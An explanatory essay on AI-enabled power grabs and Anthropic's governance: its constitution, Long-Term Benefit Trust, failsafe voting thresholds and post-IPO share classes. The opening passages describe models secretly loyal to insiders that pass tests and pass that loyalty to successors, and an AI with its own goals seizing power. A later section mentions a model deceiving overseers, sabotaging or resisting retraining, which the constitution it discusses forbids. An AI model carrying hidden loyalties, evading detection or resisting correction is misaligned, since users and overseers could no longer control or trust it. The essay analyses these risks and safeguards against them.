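A few senior people at a developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its users. If the model passed the usual tests, the company could sell it to ministries and armed forces. Since models help to build their successors, this one could give the next generation the same loyalty. Years later, systems throughout the state could act together for people whom nobody suspected.

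The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A developer that uses its AI to speed up research could get far ahead of everyone else and keep its best systems to itself. Its leaders would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, with no comparable force to oppose them.

The argument rests on some large assumptions. AI would have to be good enough to replace people in armies and governments, including in physical work. The leading group would have to stay ahead, which is hard when rivals are only months behind. And a secret loyalty would have to go undetected by people looking for one. Governments pose a danger too. A head of state already commands an army, so handing AI to the government could make a coup easier.

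A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raises another problem for the plotters. They would have to trust their AI completely, because they couldn't easily use people to check it while they were seizing power. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have made it easy for the AI to take power instead.

Even if the argument holds only in part, AI would weaken a check on company leaders that exists today. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Engineers still direct and review much of that work, so they are far from powerless. But as AI takes over more of the directing and reviewing, executives will worry less about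 threats to resign.

### Could the model refuse?

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to help seize power, one answer is to build AI that also refuses. Anthropic attempts this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models and which sets out how they should behave and why. Seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's help, and Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, and one is to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

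To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Buchanan and Keohane asked similar questions about international institutions.

Claude's ability to refuse company leaders is a check worth having. If a lone executive asked an ordinary copy of Claude to help rig an election, it should refuse, and the executive would then have to involve more people, any of whom might talk.

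A model's refusal is a weak check on the company that trains it. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it, and it can also train specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully cover. A soldier's conscience is a useful check partly because no general can edit it and because each soldier has their own. Copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all comply, and a plotter could split the work into pieces that look harmless.

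Anthropic also limits how far Claude may take a refusal. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it, or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this limit, because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But the limit also means that a leader who controls the training process can corrupt the model, for example by training away its refusals.

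People therefore have to guard the training process. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid their models to help with coups, including when staff use them internally, and let outside auditors check the models for secret loyalties. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training would also help. A model's refusal to help with a coup could then be a strong second barrier, but without these controls it mainly protects against people who do not control the training.

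### What leaders have said about their own power

Several leaders of these companies argued against concentrated control years ago. In 2016, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

A year later, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Elon Musk and Altman to warn that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise, and they did not want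 a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The two had their own stake in the outcome, so their email isn't neutral evidence about Musk or Altman. But they were writing in private, with no public to impress, and they objected to the structure whatever Musk's intentions were. Musk now has a secure voting majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

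In June 2023, Altman said at a Bloomberg conference that people should not have to trust any one person with this technology. He pointed out that he had no supervoting shares and that OpenAI's board could fire him. He also said that control of the board should spread to all of humanity over time. The board fired him that November, but he was back within days.

Amodei was just as direct in the November 2025 interview, telling CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley* reported that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied that no one had. He said this discomfort was why he has long argued for regulation, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)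 reported that by September 2026, AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

These admissions are to the leaders' credit, but none of them transferred any power. A year after Amodei's interview, Anthropic listed its shares with the founders' voting majority in place. A leader can sincerely want a legitimate authority to take over and still prefer to keep control until one does, but outsiders can't easily tell such a leader from one who simply wants to keep control.

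### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the argument turned to whether people should eventually give some of this power to AI itself. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the figures show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI proves more reliable than people at averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to insist on human control.

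Mills linked this view to Amodei's statements. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said that for decisions critical to life or safety, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

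Rivals had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he argued, society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for that, and the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks automation is often desirable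 but sometimes needs limits. He also accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Axios stood by its report. A spokesperson told Castro that the article "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

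Much of what the two sides said is compatible. Mills described the views of some employees and quoted Amodei on particular areas of life. Amodei denied favouring a general surrender, and the quotations don't show that he favoured one. He did address one of his earlier remarks, although The Straits Times wrote that he had not. Mills had quoted him as saying that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for them. He did not explain his remark about life-critical decisions.

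His distinction is harder to apply to that remark. Driving a car is a task and passing a law is governing, but deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is both. Building the next AI model is also a task, though it could affect how people live more than most laws do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he didn't say how much supervision is enough. He thinks no single decision-maker should settle such questions, and expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers each to settle some of them. For now, his company and its competitors decide how much of their own research to automate.

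His argument against autocracy also applies to the founders of an AI company. If making better decisions would not give AI the right to govern, it does not give them that right either. Amodei would probably agree, given what he told CBS News. He would then have to defend the founders' voting majority on other grounds, perhaps as a temporary arrangement, and say what would end it.

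## How was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust designed?

In 2021, the year they started the company, Anthropic's founders planned an outside check on it by writing a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round, the Series A. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic worked with outside lawyers to find weaknesses in the legal structure. When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to give the committee's successor, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its own class of shares.

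The company also changed the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company and sets out the rights of its shares. In the 2021 version, Anthropic undertook to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Later versions have "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither phrase is specific enough to settle whether directors should release a particular model, so a lot depends on who the directors are and who can replace them.

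### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

Directors usually have good reasons to favour stockholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic described this problem when it announced the trust in September 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but people living near a polluting factory can't, because they have no contract with it. Economists call a company's effects on such outsiders externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones, from national security risks to economic disruption, before laws were updated to deal with them.

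Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) let Anthropic's directors weigh interests other than those of stockholders, but stockholders still decided whether directors kept their seats. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024), Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate." He said a company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its researchers become more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it before launch. If investors elect the whole board, a director who votes for more testing may lose the next election.

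Anthropic wanted the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether leaders had enough reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. It didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the trust hard to evaluate, because several quiet years would look much the same whether the trustees were a strong safeguard or a useless one.

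### Five people without shares

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also allows purpose trusts, which trustees run to achieve a stated purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) why they used this form. John Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

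The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have no duty to put safety first. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, whose directors must disregard stockholders' interests on safety and security questions. Anthropic's trustees and directors can balance the three aims however they wish. A trustee who thought that falling behind competitors would do more harm than releasing a flawed model could properly support the release.

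The trust has places for five voting trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. (A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.) Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation;
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development nonprofit Evidence Action;
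- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety;
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US.

After that, the trustees elect their own successors, as many hospital boards do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but don't need their agreement. Since each group of trustees chooses the next, the company's original choices could influence the trust for a long time.

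Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve again. Morley and colleagues wanted short terms so that trustees would regularly re-evaluate one another. Because trustees need their colleagues' votes each year, they could lose their seats for not doing the work, but also for being alone in wanting to confront the company. Management can't vote anyone out, so the annual election poses little risk to a united group of trustees.

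Fried and Reiter are less comfortable with people who choose their own successors. They call such people "agents without principals" because nobody outside the group can ordinarily replace them. But the designers provided some outside accountability by letting the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms.

The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden would far outweigh its benefit. These exceptions are reasonable, but Anthropic decides first whether one applies, and trustees will struggle to contest a refusal when they don't know what was withheld.

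### From one director to a majority

The trustees' main power comes from the Class T shares, which only the trust holds. These shares have almost no financial value, but they let the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic described this as creating "a different kind of stockholder". Voting shares have a practical advantage over a promise to follow the trustees' advice, because company law already makes stockholders' votes binding.

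The trust gained this power in stages. Anthropic argued that young companies work best with simple governance and affect more outsiders as they grow. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. Each stage would take effect on a fixed date, or earlier if the company raised enough money.

| Directors the trust could elect | Latest date | Funding milestone | When the right began |
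| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | – | – | 2023 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | $5 billion raised | July 2024 |
| Three of five | 24 May 2027 | Eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion | November 2024 |

The $5 billion milestone comes from Fried and Reiter's reading of the certificate, and TIME gives the dates the rights began. The exact wording of the last milestone appears in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust gained the right to elect a majority two and a half years before the deadline, but the trust was slower to fill its seats.

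Stockholders elected the other two directors. One of those seats belonged to investors from the Series C round onwards, who would otherwise have had no director of their own. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven directors, four of them elected by the trust. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust can apparently remove these four at any time without giving a reason. When they wrote in May 2026, none of the four was also a trustee. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that at OpenAI, by contrast, nearly every director of the controlling nonprofit also sits on the company's board.

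Even with a majority of the board, the trust's directors could not decide everything on their own. Between 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause to its certificate covering matters listed in a separate agreement with investors. Approving one of these could require either the vote of the investors' director or at least 61% of the board. Three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would fall just short. The agreement was not public at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the list included dismissing the chief executive.

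After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it had elected three directors. The spokesperson did not mention the indirect route, in which the directors elected by the trust remove the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see something similar happening at Anthropic.

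The Class T shares also give trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. For instance, Anthropic had to give them five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half the votes, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he didn't know what the downsides would be for the company. The right to notice doesn't let trustees block an action. They could use the five days to object or to change their directors, but they would need to have replacements ready.

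### The failsafe

Anthropic and its lawyers provided three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board;
- a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The time limit on the second method makes sense because otherwise the trustees and the directors they had chosen could have rewritten the rules together without asking any investor.

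Anthropic called the third method a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Morley and colleagues gave two reasons for it. The trust was so new that its rules needed some flexibility, and stockholders needed protection against what the trustees might do. Anthropic wrote that something like this is rarely right on the first try. But a trust that stockholders could easily dissolve would be useless when the stakes were high. The compromise was to raise the required majority over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

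The trust's novelty is a good reason to allow amendments, but it doesn't explain why stockholders should be able to make them without the trustees. Stockholders stand to lose the most money when a trust does its job, so they are the most tempted to change it for the wrong reasons. A court or an independent panel could also have corrected a badly designed trust. The better explanation is that Anthropic needed billions of dollars from investors, who might have refused to put their money under the control of five people they could never remove.

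### How many votes would it have taken?

The failsafe needed 75% of the votes at first and 85% later, but there was another way to reach the threshold. The full clause in the certificate, which AI Lab Watch quoted, divides voting stock into the founders' common stock and the preferred stock that investors buy. It also treats the Series A investors of 2021 separately from later ones.

| Who had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
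| --- | --- | --- |
| *Either* holders of this share of all votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| *Or* all three of these groups: | | |
| Founders, by their voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A investors | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other investors with votes | A majority | At least 75% |

The count excluded the trust's own shares and all non-voting stock. The March 2025 certificate had the same thresholds for the later period. The increase came a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority, so the lower threshold still applied during the trust's first year with full powers. Stein-Perlman thought this timing made Anthropic's statement that the majorities would rise "as the Trust's power phases in" misleading, if Anthropic was referring to this clause.

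Agreement by groups always took fewer votes than the headline figures suggest. Suppose the founders hold a fraction *f* of all votes, Series A investors *a* and other investors *p*. From November 2025, the smallest successful coalition needed 0.75*f* + 0.5*a* + 0.75*p* of all votes. Since the three fractions add to at most 1, that share cannot exceed 75%. Before that date, the corresponding figure was just over half.

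Suppose, for example, that there are 100 votes, of which the seven founders hold 35 (5 each), employees and other holders of common stock hold 10, Series A investors hold 15 and later investors hold 40. These numbers are invented, because the public documents of the time did not show who held which votes. The equal split among the founders is realistic, though, since Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of them at the end of September 2026.

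| Coalition (assumed holdings) | Votes | Enough before November 2025? | Enough afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone except the founders | 65 | No | No |
| Four founders, 8 Series A votes, 21 later investors' votes | 49 | Yes, by groups | No |
| Five founders, all Series A and later investors | 80 | Yes, either way | No |
| Six founders, 8 Series A votes, 30 later investors' votes | 68 | Yes, by groups | Yes, by groups |

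Under the later rules, the coalition with 68 votes succeeds but the one with 80 fails. The larger coalition includes five of seven equal founders, who hold only 71% of the founders' stock, and its 80 votes are short of the 85 needed overall. Adding the other common stockholders would bring it to 90 votes, enough to succeed.

With these holdings, investors could never have used the failsafe without help from founders. If the founders instead held 15% of the votes or less, everyone else together could reach 85% from November 2025. The founders owned about 10% of the company when it listed. Their share of the votes was larger because Amazon and Google, two of the biggest investors, held no voting stock, but that doesn't show whether it was above 15%.

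According to AI Lab Watch, amending the trust's rights in the certificate required approval from at least 75% of the directors as well as the stockholders' votes. On a board of five, that was four directors, including at least two of the three whom the trust could elect. If the same rule applied to the board of seven, it would take six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. The trustees could also have replaced a director who seemed likely to approve such a change. Once the trust had filled its seats, the board requirement was probably a stronger protection than any of the stockholder thresholds, unless there was a way around it in another document.

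### Was the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman had not seen the certificate when he published *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024. He pointed out that stockholders could change or abolish the trust, that Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority this required, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes. Stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

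He also suspected that the percentages would look bad, because Anthropic could easily have published them and hadn't. He objected to the secrecy. He wasn't arguing for an all-powerful trust, and accepted that someone might need to step in if the trustees failed or acted illegitimately.

Two weeks later he obtained the certificates from the state of Delaware. They resolved some of these questions by giving the thresholds and the dates on which the trust would gain its seats. He found nothing seriously wrong in them, which he called "a small positive update", and later tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable. Amazon and Google also turned out to have no votes. The suspicion that Anthropic was hiding embarrassing percentages was therefore wrong, though it was fair while the company was citing the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

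He also worried that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust might let them control it. In a later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that, according to someone independent, this right is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if trustees break the trust's rules. He had not verified this.

Other questions remained open because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers and duties. The agreement might have contained an easier way to weaken the trust than amending the certificate. Morley and colleagues wrote that the agreement, the certificate and the other main contracts all used the same amendment process, which suggests there was no easier way. They were in a position to know, but they had drafted the documents for Anthropic, and outsiders couldn't check their account. Outsiders also couldn't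 tell how easily Anthropic could create new votes or move existing ones to friendlier holders. Two years later, after reading the 2026 certificate, Fried and Reiter wrote that the full details of the override were still not public.

Stein-Perlman, however, read one clause of the certificate as preventing Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers until the trust itself chose to convert its Class T shares. On that reading, the failsafe could never work. He thought this "seems crazy" and that he had probably misunderstood the clause.

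Readers of his first post disagreed about what the investors' behaviour implied about the trust's power. One doubted that Amazon and Google would have put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees could halt its work for months or years, and concluded that the investors must have more power than the trust. Others replied that venture investors often accept some risk of losing everything if the expected return is high enough, and that these investors may have thought a long pause was unlikely. The replies are more convincing, because the investments are evidence of what investors expected the trustees to do, but little evidence of what the trustees could legally do.

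Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, agrees with Stein-Perlman that the failsafe would restrain the trustees, but considers this an advantage. He told Gioino that he expects trustees to back off if investors strongly object, so they can push the company in a certain direction but "they can't go too far". In a paper with Reiter, he argues that guardians whom investors can't remove may do serious damage to the company and to their own cause, as he thinks happened at OpenAI in 2023. He and Reiter concede that trustees who can be removed are more likely to do too little. Fried added that nobody had yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

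How much the threat would have restrained trustees depends on who could have carried it out. If the founders held as many votes as in the example, investors could not have carried it out alone, so trustees could have supported cautious founders against impatient investors without much risk. The trustees would have been in a weaker position if founders and investors both wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe. Only the trust's own directors, and whatever the unpublished agreement contained, would then have stood in the way. Anthropic replaced these rules for its 2026 listing, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

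## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Two bodies share control of Anthropic. The trust elects most of the board of directors, and Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, has a majority in every vote that goes to shareholders generally. People who have bought shares since trading began on 19 November 2026 can't outvote the founders or choose the directors the trust elects.

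Anthropic set out this structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended before the listing. The company told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on the Nasdaq. Two of the five consist of a single share.

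| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the vote in total | A full share in the company's value |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
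| F (one share) | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | Nothing |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the result of these votes "regardless of how they vote".

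According to Libnanews, the voting weight of the founders' single Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If all Class A shares together have *V* votes, the Class F share has *V* × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1.004*V*. When Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes. Most companies with supervoting shares give each one a fixed number of votes, so their founders can lose their majority as they sell shares or the company issues new ones.

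Class N gives business partners a financial stake without a vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of Anthropic. They were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. If they carried votes, whoever directed the fund would have a powerful voting bloc. Class N shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so sales by the fund would gradually dilute other Class A holders' votes but not the founders' 50.1%.

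Suppliers also have more influence than their voting rights suggest. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to finance some of the payments. Both companies can put pressure on Anthropic outside shareholder votes, because it cannot train models without their hardware.

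### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

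Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Most questions need a simple majority, and some need a larger one. If no majority forms, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the votes cast by Class A shareholders, subject to a quorum.

The seven founders will always produce a majority on a yes-or-no vote unless someone abstains, but if one of them leaves, the remaining six can tie. Suppose they split evenly over a shareholder proposal, and 70% of the Class A votes cast are in favour. The Class F share would then cast 70% of its votes in favour and 30% against, so the Class A shareholders would decide the result. The founders therefore have a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a meeting.

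The founders also vote their own Class A shares and don't have to vote them the same way as the Class F shares. Each founder's shares carry about 1.6% of the general vote.

| Founders voting together | From Class F | From their own shares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 50.1% | 11.2% | 61.3% |
| Four, with the other three opposed | 50.1% | 6.4% | 56.5% |
| All seven, after giving away 80% of their shares | 50.1% | 2.2% | 52.3% |

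Four founders can therefore win any vote that needs only a simple majority, even if every other shareholder, including the other three founders, votes against them. Together, those four own less than 6% of the company.

The third row shows how Class F affects the founders' charity pledges. In September, before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that without special shares the founders' combined stake would give them only a limited voice. With Class F, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote, according to Lichtenberg. Once the founders have honoured their pledges, they will own about 2% of the company and still decide its general votes. This separates control from its financial consequences, which worried Fama and Jensen.

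### When the founders' majority ends

Class F has no fixed expiry date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic waits another 450 days and then buys the share back for nothing, according to Libnanews. The two periods total about a year and a half. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end Class F.

Class F can continue with only three founders, and any two of them would be a majority. If those three included the Amodei siblings, the siblings could together decide any general vote that needed only a simple majority.

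Mowshowitz expects Class F to end well after the date Anthropic predicts for the singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow. If he is right, the founders will keep their majority while Anthropic makes its most consequential decisions.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will vote on general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic will also switch to a staggered board, with directors split into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms and face election in different years. If the board still has seven members, the groups might have two, two and three directors, so an investor would need to win elections in at least two different years to gain a majority of four seats. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered boards this century because annual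 elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

As long as the trust elects four directors, shareholders can never win more than three seats. The staggered board would matter most if the trust lost its power. Anthropic has planned for this. Its rules would still require directors to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if someone with no commitment to its mission acquired the Class T share. But that purpose is so broad that a new owner's directors could probably justify most of what they wanted to do.

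### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei should no longer run the company, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three and replace him.

If some of the four refused, the trust could remove them and elect people who agreed. Founder LLC could not stop this, because Class F carries no vote on those seats and shareholders don't vote on who is chief executive. On paper, the founders' 50.1% gives them no veto over Amodei's dismissal.

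However, the directors elected by the trust lose their majority of one if one of their seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, listed only three such directors in early October, with the trust's fourth seat vacant. That left the board split three to three, and the certificate then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. If the certificate adopted for the listing kept this rule, a vacancy might let a chief executive survive an attempt to remove him. The trust could prevent this by filling the seat first.

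The trust's power over its own seats may also have exceptions. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and Mowshowitz calls one of the seats "trickier" than the rest. Any restriction on a single seat could leave the trust without a majority.

Amodei would also keep some power after his dismissal. Shareholders elect him to the board, so the trust could not remove him as a director, and the other founders could keep re-electing him. He would still have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC as long as he remained an eligible member. His successor would have to run the company with him on the board and six of his co-founders controlling the general vote.

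The trust would therefore need a candidate the staff would accept. It would also need to be confident that the founders would not retaliate against it.

### If the founders wanted to weaken the trust

The founders cannot use their majority to rewrite the trust's rights by themselves. Libnanews reports that Class T has conditions for amendment separate from the general vote. Adding directors would not help the founders either, because the trust's directors must make up a majority of the authorised seats. Delaware law ordinarily requires a company's board to propose a change to its certificate before shareholders vote on it. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board and could replace directors who supported a change it opposed.

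In the certificate in force shortly before the listing, loops found no provision that let other shareholders, including the founders, override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar obstacle in an earlier certificate and assumed he had misread it.

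Employees now share in control of Anthropic through Class E. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's cover page is much vaguer, giving Class E a vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes as "specified protections". These descriptions support only the narrower conclusion that employees have a vote on some of the company's safeguards. They don't establish that employees can abolish the trust, or how large a majority they would need.

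If Mowshowitz is right, the new rule is an important change from the earlier failsafe, which gave investors a large say in amending the trust. Now that anyone can buy Class A shares, a similar rule would let a hostile investor buy votes against the trust on the open market. Letting founders and employees decide would prevent that, but it would also mean the trustees could be overruled by the people they are most likely to disagree with, since a dispute over whether to release a model would probably set the trust against management.

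How well employees could protect the trust depends partly on which employees have the votes. Mowshowitz reports that Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. In an invented example, 50 early engineers have each pledged 100,000 shares and 2,000 newer colleagues have each pledged 1,000. The engineers would have 5 million of the 7 million votes, or 71%. They could reach a two-thirds majority without any of their colleagues, but not a three-quarters majority.

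One advantage of tying votes to pledges is that employees who have promised their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a higher share price, so they should be less prone to the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe. But they still work for the founders, who can influence their careers, and many joined because they trusted those founders. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees would be a much better safeguard if they could vote by secret ballot after hearing directly from the trustees.

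Class E expires when Class F does, so founders and employees would then lose this way of overruling the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trust would therefore be strongest after the founders had left, when it could no longer restrain them.

### The controlled-company exemption

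Like Meta, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, in its case because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which Nasdaq would normally reserve for independent directors. The trust's power, which Anthropic created partly as a check on management, has therefore allowed an executive to join the committee.

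This probably matters less than it appears to. The trust has the final vote on its four directors, and Founder LLC can decide who fills the other three seats whatever the committee recommends. Most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the safety and risk committee consisted of two directors elected by the trust: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

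Still, Anthropic did not have to use the exemption. Nominating committees commonly oversee a company's governance rules as well as its board candidates. An independent committee would have been better placed to question the founders' role in both, and the founders would still have kept all their votes.

### Does Anthropic need this much protection from its shareholders?

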